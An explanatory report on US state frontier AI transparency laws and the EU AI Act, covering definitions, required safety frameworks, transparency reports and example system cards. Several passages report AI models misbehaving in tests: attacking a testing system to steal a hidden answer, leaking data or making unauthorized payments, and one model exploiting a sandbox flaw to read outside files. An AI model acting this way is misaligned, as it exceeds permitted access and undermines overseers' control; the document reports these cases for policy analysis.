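# What frontier AI developers must publish about their models and risks: content, readability and updates

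## Who must publish, and which documents

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models to publish information about those models and about how the companies manage severe risks. California enacted the first such state law in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted close copies, and the European Union regulates many of the same companies under its AI Act.

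The state laws mostly leave the choice of safety measures to the developer. A large company sets its own danger thresholds and picks its own safeguards, but it must publish and follow them, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it does not. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is implementing its law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the relevant expertise, while public bodies get powers to check the companies' claims.

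### Which models and developers the laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, contains definitions that the other two states repeat almost word for word. The first is of a foundation model, which is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, produces general-purpose output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. This includes the large language models behind chatbots but not a program that only reads X-rays.

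A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm McDermott noted in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that this figure matches the one in Executive Order 14110, a 2023 federal order on AI. The count covers the model's whole training history, including any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) after the original run. For example, a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in the original run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone.

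The computing power used to train a model is only a rough indicator of how dangerous it is. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025) warned that as training becomes more efficient, a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less computing power, so a highly capable model could fall outside the law. To address this, the Legislature required California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

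A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power. Because intending to use it is enough, the law covers a company before its training run is over. On the natural reading, the definition excludes a startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model with a thousandth of the original computing power, since the startup has not itself used 10^26 operations. Industry groups also wanted the Legislature to state that the original developer's duties do not extend to versions that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified, but the enacted law contains no such statement.

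A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer or shares a controlling owner with it, so a small lab inside a big corporate group counts as large regardless of its own revenue. An independent lab with $400 million in revenue is not large, even if its model is equally powerful, and it has far fewer duties.

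The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to this revenue test, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too. They quoted *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report commissioned by the governor, which cautioned against thresholds based on company size and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a developer that such thresholds can miss. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended a two-tier system, with a baseline for every frontier developer and heavier duties for companies that can afford them. However, the baseline is only weakly enforceable, because in all three states the civil penalty for failing to publish applies only to large frontier developers.

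Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This includes selling access to a few business customers and posting the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for anyone to download. It does not include giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing, or use by the developer's own staff, however heavy. Excluding internal use greatly affects what the public gets to see.

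Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
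- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information available in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

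These laws therefore do not cover many common worries about AI. Bad medical advice that injures thousands of people one at a time is not a single incident, and biased hiring and lost jobs are not on the list. It is harder to say whether the laws cover a human hacker who uses a model as a tool and directs every step. The cyberattack clause would probably not apply, even if the damage passes $1 billion, because there seems to be meaningful human oversight.

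### Four kinds of document

Each large frontier developer has a standing safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company tests its models for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies and who inside the company is responsible. The company must post the framework on its website and review it at least once a year.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report on its website for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, before or when it deploys the model. Smaller developers need only give basic facts, such as the release date and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Many developers already release a long "system card" or "model card" with each new model, and all three states accept it in place of a separate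 report if it contains the required information.

Developers file a separate report with the government for each incident. A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident, such as a death caused by loss of control of a model, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports. All the developers' reports are exempt from public-records laws, so outsiders will have to rely on official annual summaries with the names removed. California's are due from January 1, 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029.

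The internal-use risk summary also goes only to the government. Companies often use a new model in-house before they sell it, and the most serious risks may emerge then, according to the committee's analysis. A large frontier developer must therefore send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses that alternative schedule, while in New York and Illinois state officials must agree to it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but late amendments moved them into confidential filings. As a result, the law requires no public report about a model that is never deployed, and readers get only the general account of internal use in the company's safety framework.

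New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement of their names, addresses and major owners, and both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Illinois requires an annual independent audit as well, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

California has no such list, so outsiders can only estimate how many companies its law covers. *What is California's AI safety law*, a Brookings article, estimates roughly five to eight. It also says the 10^26 threshold is far above any existing training run. That seems inconsistent with the estimate, because the law covers a company only if it has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold.

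### From voluntary disclosure to law

Developers published documents of this kind before any law required them to. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, that developers release each model with a short document on its intended uses and performance for different groups of people. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new models. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. Together these pledges covered both kinds of public document that state laws now require, but no regulator could enforce them. By 2025, according to the Assembly committee, model cards varied so widely in depth that some models could look safer than others merely because of how their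 developers wrote them up.

California's first attempt at a law would have required much more than publication. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to cover models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down before they began training. The bill would also have required outside audits and prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first offense and 30% for later ones.

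Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and he called for rules based more firmly on evidence. He then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It cited the tobacco industry, whose companies concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, as one historical parallel.

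Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of this advice and dropped most of the direct controls. In the last weeks, opponents got legislators to weaken the bill further: they removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. A few earlier state bills had addressed potentially catastrophic AI risks, but SB 53 was the first to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

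New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after agreeing changes with the legislature. She objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the original text with one close to California's. Among the remaining differences, Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The New York law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules,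 including new publication requirements.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template. The Illinois law's main addition is the audits that California's legislators had removed.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models of all sizes and places its heaviest duties on those with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and lets regulators designate other models on grounds such as the number of users. These duties don't depend on the developer's revenue. Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission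 published in July 2025. A developer that signs it sends its safety framework and its reports on individual models to the Commission's AI Office, and publishes summaries only if that is necessary to manage systemic risk. The American states, by contrast, require publication from the start. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* argues that a broad international consensus is forming on frontier AI, although disagreement about definitions and scope persists.

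### The laws compared

| Law | Developers covered | Public documents | Enforcer and maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 operations), with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework; transparency reports | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Safety framework; transparency reports | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
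| Illinois: SB 315 | Same thresholds | Safety framework; transparency reports; audit summary and redacted audit report | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU: AI Act with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models, with the heaviest duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Summary of training data; for signatories of the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where necessary | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

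California's date comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) because the statute doesn't include one. New York's date comes from the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its Section 10, headed "Frontier AI framework", postpones the safety framework and annual audit duties to January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins. Section 10 also contains the duties to publish transparency reports and submit internal-use risk summaries. It sets no later date for these, so they start in 2027, along with incident reports.

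Law firms' accounts can leave a different impression. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the "AI framework" provisions start in 2028, which a reader could take to mean all of Section 10. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes transparency reports under a heading that opens with the 2028 date. It also gives New York's thresholds as 100 people harmed and $100 million in computing costs, neither of which appears in the amended RAISE Act.

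Illinois's requirements start at different times, so throughout 2027 a large developer that deploys a new model must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its safety framework, even though Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. This gap should matter little, because California already requires a framework and New York will from January 1, 2027.

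## What must be published about safety protocols

Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code lists ten topics that a large frontier developer's safety framework must cover, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. The list does not require the developer to promise to stop developing a model that proves too dangerous.

### The ten required matters

The examples below come from two companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the company's official framework under California's SB 53. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers similar topics, but it contains no statement that Google relies on it for SB 53.

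1. The developer must describe how it builds national standards, international standards and industry best practices into its framework. OpenAI names ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

2. It must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them. OpenAI has three tiers for weapons risks. A model reaches the second if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

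3. It must describe the safeguards it applies in response to those tests. For models that reach a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind lists options such as monitoring, user verification and fixes for "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

4. It must describe how it reviews the test results and the safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further safeguards reduce that risk sufficiently.

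5. It must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, including independent evaluators.

6. It must describe how it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Google DeepMind looks for new capabilities or performance gains that could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

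7. It must describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders. OpenAI lists encryption, detailed access logs and a rule that more than one person must approve access.

8. It must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. It then investigates the cause and checks whether it has a legal duty to report.

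9. It must describe the internal governance that makes sure all this happens. OpenAI makes one of its companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with the California law, and it presents major changes to the framework to a safety committee of its foundation's board.

10. It must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Google DeepMind singles out high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. Once a model reaches certain thresholds, these uses need approval from an internal governance body.

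OpenAI's text on internal use may be too narrow for California's tenth item, which covers all catastrophic risk from internal use and gives circumvention of oversight as one example. OpenAI applies its risk process to deployed models, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. But an employee who used an unreleased model to design a pathogen would also create a risk from internal use, even if the model obeyed every instruction. Google DeepMind addresses misuse by insiders and considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now.

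### "Approaches" in California, "handles" in New York

California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten items. The New York Legislature copied the items but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither statute defines these words. In ordinary usage, an approach can be a general method or even an intention, while handling something means dealing with it. "In detail" also sets a minimum level of explanation that California's text lacks.

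The California wording allows developers to set thresholds that differ widely in how specific they are, as two thresholds for the same danger show. Both concern AI that speeds up AI research, which OpenAI treats as a possible route to losing control of a model. Google DeepMind sets its first threshold at "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is much more specific. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quote its threshold in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*: an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

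An outsider with the right data could check whether OpenAI had passed its threshold, but not whether Google had, because Google alone decides what "substantially" means. Both companies still describe how they approach setting a threshold, so both texts seem to satisfy California's requirement. Google's wording used to be more precise. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

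New York's wording makes Google's threshold harder to defend, but Google would have a reasonable case because the rest of its framework explains the testing process at some length. This includes the "alert thresholds" that Google sets a little below the dangerous level to give itself time to respond. The governance section is weaker. In three sentences, Google says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" but names no committee or officer, whereas version 2.0 named three councils. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the new section "thin". The section might pass as an account of Google's approach, but it doesn't show who handles what, so it probably falls short of New York's standard.

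Some statements seem to have too little detail to meet even California's requirements. In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", according to Stelling and colleagues, who gave it 0% for measures to protect its models from theft. In that statement, xAI claims to have security practices but doesn't describe any.

More specific wording is available to any company that wants it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains a cyberattack threshold with numbers in it: a model crosses the line when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The template also commits the developer to a light round of tests each time effective compute doubles. (Effective compute is training computation adjusted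 for improvements in method.)

A state can penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. It is much easier to catch a company skipping a test if it promised tests at every doubling than if it promised them "as appropriate." Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear what would count as a violation in California.

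Vague wording also makes it harder for journalists and employees, the people most likely to notice a breach, to compare what a company promised with what it did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. New York's "in detail" requirement should help, particularly if the state's new AI office writes rules explaining what the phrase means.

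### Why some companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a voluntary safety policy and a separate framework for legal compliance. Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 and added a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework when it published its Frontier Governance Framework.

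The law applies to the framework a company designates for legal compliance. OpenAI states that its Frontier Governance Framework is its "Frontier AI Framework" under California's SB 53. Anthropic said that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve this purpose and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A company that breaks a promise made only in its voluntary policy does not thereby violate its legal framework.

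Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want a place to set out their own views of good practice. Anthropic uses its voluntary policy to describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and does not depend on legal computing thresholds.

The definitions differ considerably. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to Stelling and colleagues. Its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, uses California's much lower figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. A risk of 200 deaths would fall under the legal document but not meet the voluntary one's definition. However, the Preparedness Framework sets a precise threshold for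 AI self-improvement, and the tiers in the legal document contain nothing as specific. If OpenAI passed that threshold and ignored it, California would have trouble treating this as a breach.

Anthropic's voluntary policy and legal framework also cover different risks. As of July 2026, Anthropic's transparency hub lists thresholds in the voluntary policy for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The legal framework includes cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation. Under the voluntary policy, Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it judges whether the benefits of its models justify their risks.

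Another practical advantage of a separate legal document is that it can serve several governments. OpenAI's is also its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. This helps explain why it covers harmful manipulation, a European category that is not part of California's definition of catastrophic risk.

Keeping some promises out of the legal framework may also limit a company's legal exposure. The law firm ZwillGen expected large developers to compile their policies into a single framework, and it warned that misleading statements could now lead to civil liability. A state can enforce fewer of a company's promises if only some are in the framework, and the company avoids California's duty to publish a justification when it makes a major change to the rest. Neither company gives limiting its exposure as a reason, but this benefit follows from how the law works.

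SB 53's requirement to explain changes covers only the commitments in a developer's legal framework. This weakens one of Anthropic's own arguments for the law, which is that it ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition grows. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its voluntary policy with a version that dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic explained the change at length, but if the old policy was purely voluntary, SB 53 did not require it to.

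California prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it in any document, including a voluntary policy. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A company could therefore face a penalty if its voluntary policy described safeguards it knew it did not have.

One can also argue that OpenAI's two documents form one legal framework. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployments, and it says that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". The statute defines a framework as documented protocols for dealing with catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. The argument is strongest for the appendix. It is weaker for the rest of the Preparedness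 Framework, because the law requires "a" framework and OpenAI has clearly said which document that is. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model showed that what a company has bound itself to do can matter a great deal in practice.

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI examined the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were grouped into four equally weighted areas. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

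Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not making commitments that their competitors have already made.

| Area | Median | Highest-scoring developer | Best provisions combined |
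|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The best individual provisions were on governance. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their rules on deciding whether to develop or deploy a model. G42, an Emirati company, promised annual external audits, and OpenAI let a board committee review management's decisions and the full board reverse them. But few companies adopted the full range of governance measures. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

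The weakest area was risk analysis, where the best provisions combined scored only 39%. No company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. None set a meaningful numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Nine companies also scored zero on finding unknown kinds of risk, and the median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%.

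Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance and risk measurement have different problems. Companies can borrow governance practices from banking or nuclear power, so low governance scores probably mean that they haven't made the effort to adopt them. Methods for measuring the risk of a frontier model may not exist yet.

The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with good practices and a short document would score badly. A company can also score well on promises it doesn't keep. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even if the threshold is far too high. Some scores depend on the researchers' judgment, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published the reasoning behind every score.

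A framework could comply with California's law, covering all ten matters, and still score poorly, because the law does not require companies to look for unknown risks or state how much risk they will accept. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checked only whether each policy contained a given element, and found provisions on how often to test models in nine of the twelve policies. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve 10% or less on the same subject. If both teams read the same versions, at least four companies had a provision that METR counted as present but contained almost nothing. Such provisions might satisfy the "approaches" wording in California's law, but they would probably not meet New York's "in detail" wording.

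Several of the scores are out of date. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced it on February 24, 2026. The researchers chose version 2.2 over the Frontier Compliance Framework because version 2.2 was more comprehensive, so the score never applied to the document that binds Anthropic in California. The OpenAI score predates the Frontier Governance Framework.

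Google DeepMind replaced version 3.0 of its framework with version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. The new version recommends stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and adds a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Meta and xAI have also revised their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these five companies' frameworks had become fuller as legal deadlines approached, but sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

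## What must be published about each model

A transparency report covers one model, while a safety framework can cover all of a company's models. In California, what the report must contain depends on the developer's size.

### The basic facts and the risk summaries

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish seven things about a new frontier model under the California Legislature's SB 53:

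- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text, images or audio;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A small developer could fit all of this on half a page, and none of it has to cover the model's dangers. If a lab with $400 million in revenue tests its new frontier model and finds that it can help a novice make a nerve agent, the lab may publish a report that gives the release date and the languages but leaves out the test. The ban on misleading statements still applies, but nothing on the list requires the lab to mention the danger.

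A large frontier developer must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it made under its safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- the other steps it took under its framework for this model.

What these summaries must cover depends on a framework that the developer writes itself. If a company's framework promises a test for biological weapons risks before each release, the report must summarize that test. If the company's researchers also run a test that the framework doesn't require, the company can argue that it need not report the result, however alarming. A company can therefore report less by promising fewer tests in its framework.

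Neither list includes the model's size, architecture, training compute or training data. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about two models that Anthropic released in June 2026, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish any of these.

### How much a summary has to contain

SB 53 does not define "summary". A developer could publish only its conclusion, such as "the model is below our threshold". It could add the scores behind the conclusion, or explain its methods well enough for outsiders to judge the scores.

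The statute lists the assessments and the results as separate requirements. A company that wrote only "we tested the model and the risk is acceptable" would probably fall short, because it would give a result with almost no account of the assessment. A paragraph that names the risks, the kind of test and the outcome would probably be enough, even without any scores. The statute encourages developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice but does not require it.

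Scores can mislead a reader who doesn't know the method. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace software, where the company counted how often a model did something like leak data or make an unauthorized payment. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 18.8% of tests without a policy on when to ask the user for approval, and in 8.0% with the policy. An honest summary could include either figure, but each alone would give readers a quite different impression of the model.

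The test method also shows how widely a good score applies, which the score alone does not. In another test, OpenAI took very hard hacking problems and hid a second answer in the testing system, where a model could get it only by attacking something outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack of this kind 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test used only two planted targets and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

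Before SB 53 took effect, companies published very different amounts of detail. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card for that model with Google's "brief overview" of its tests on Gemini 3 Pro. He complained that both companies described tests without giving the results, Google much more than Anthropic. Google publishes its full results in separate safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. This fits the law, which requires only the summary, but the separate reports help the public only if readers know they exist.

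*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an analysis of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes a stricter standard, under which an outsider could follow the company's reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. SB 53 requires developers to publish some of these pieces but not to show how they connect.

### A system card from September 2026

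Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages. It covers both because they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organizations Anthropic has vetted. The table compares the card with California's eleven items.

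| California's item | What the card contains | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Website | anthropic.com, on the title page | Present |
| Way to contact the developer | A link to Anthropic's support page | Present |
| Release date | September 1, 2026, as the date of the card | Present, by inference |
| Languages | A statement that Claude is multilingual and that quality varies by language | Thin |
| Kinds of output | Text only | Present |
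| Intended uses | General use for Fable; vetted biology and security work for Mythos | Thin |
| Restrictions on use | A link to the Usage Policy, and a description of what Fable's safeguards block | Present, partly by link |
| Risk assessments | Chapters on chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, misalignment and cyberattacks | Present, with a possible gap on nuclear and radiological risks |
| Results | A judgment on each main risk, with the tests behind it | Present |
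| Outside evaluators | A statement that Anthropic ran most tests itself, and sections on external testing | Present |
| Other steps under the framework | Safeguards, restricted access and updates to the company's risk assessment | Present |

The least detailed entries are among the easiest to fill in. A Yoruba speaker cannot tell from the word "multilingual" whether Anthropic supports Yoruba. Anthropic could list the languages it has tested, even if a language model has no fixed list of languages because it learns them to different degrees from its training data. The card also includes results from two multilingual tests, but a reader looking for a supported language would have to find them near page 200.

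Readers of Anthropic's card have to follow a link to the Usage Policy to find most restrictions on use. SB 53 requires the report to contain the restrictions, but its section on transparency reports does not address links. If Anthropic later changed the policy, someone reading the old card might find only the new rules.

The title of the main risk chapter, "RSP evaluations", is a more legally significant problem. It refers to the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, whereas California requires summaries of assessments under the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic explains in the card that its tests follow both documents, but a reader cannot easily tell which results the law required it to publish.

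Neither the card's executive summary nor its table of contents mentions radiological or nuclear threats, which Anthropic includes in its legal framework. If Anthropic assessed this model for nuclear risk under the framework, it must publish a summary of the result, though one sentence might be enough.

The card gives much more than conclusions about the risks it does highlight. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

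A shorter summary could leave out details that readers need to judge a test result. Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without safeguards could run a campaign to influence people, and the score fell within the range for the company's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models had started to reach the top of the test's scale and the targets were simulated people. A summary could have said only that the test did not show that the model had crossed the threshold, which would have been accurate. Because Anthropic published the score and its reasoning, readers can decide whether they agree.

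Much of the card goes beyond what the law requires. The chapters on weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks fill about 45 pages, while another 40 cover the model's general abilities and 27 cover its possible welfare. The card also includes tests on subjects unlikely to involve 50 deaths in a single incident, namely child safety, self-harm, political bias and election information.

Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated this as low severity. It was probably not a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt, and developers report even those incidents to the state confidentially. The public knows about it because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

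Anthropic replaced the model ten weeks later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Judging by Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new version's card has the same main risk and safety chapters, so the September card is still a fair example of the company's practice.

### Training data

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains one sentence on where the model's training data came from. The company says it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic's September card gives slightly more detail. It lists public information from the internet, public and private data sets, and synthetic data from other models. It also describes the company's web crawler, which follows website owners' instructions about what it may copy. SB 53 doesn't require either company's description, but two other laws require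 developers to publish information about training data.

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, covers generative AI systems that are available to the public in California and were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. Developers had to post documentation of their training data by January 1, 2026, and must do so before each later release. The law has no threshold for computing power or revenue, and it applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's system. A startup that fine-tunes another company's frontier model may therefore have duties under AB 2013 even though SB 53 does not cover it.

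The documentation must include a high-level summary of the data sets. Among other things, the developer must give:

- the sources or owners of the data;
- the number of data points, which can be a general range;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- when the developer collected the data;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

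Like "summary" in SB 53, "high-level" in AB 2013 does not specify how much detail a developer must give. Both "publicly available websites" and a list of ten thousand named sites describe sources, but only the list would help a newspaper find out whether a developer had used its articles. A developer can post the required documentation on a separate page, so a short passage in a system card does not by itself violate AB 2013.

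The EU's AI Act divides information about a model among three audiences. Developers must prepare technical documentation, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training computation and energy use, and give it to regulators on request. They must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content for the public.

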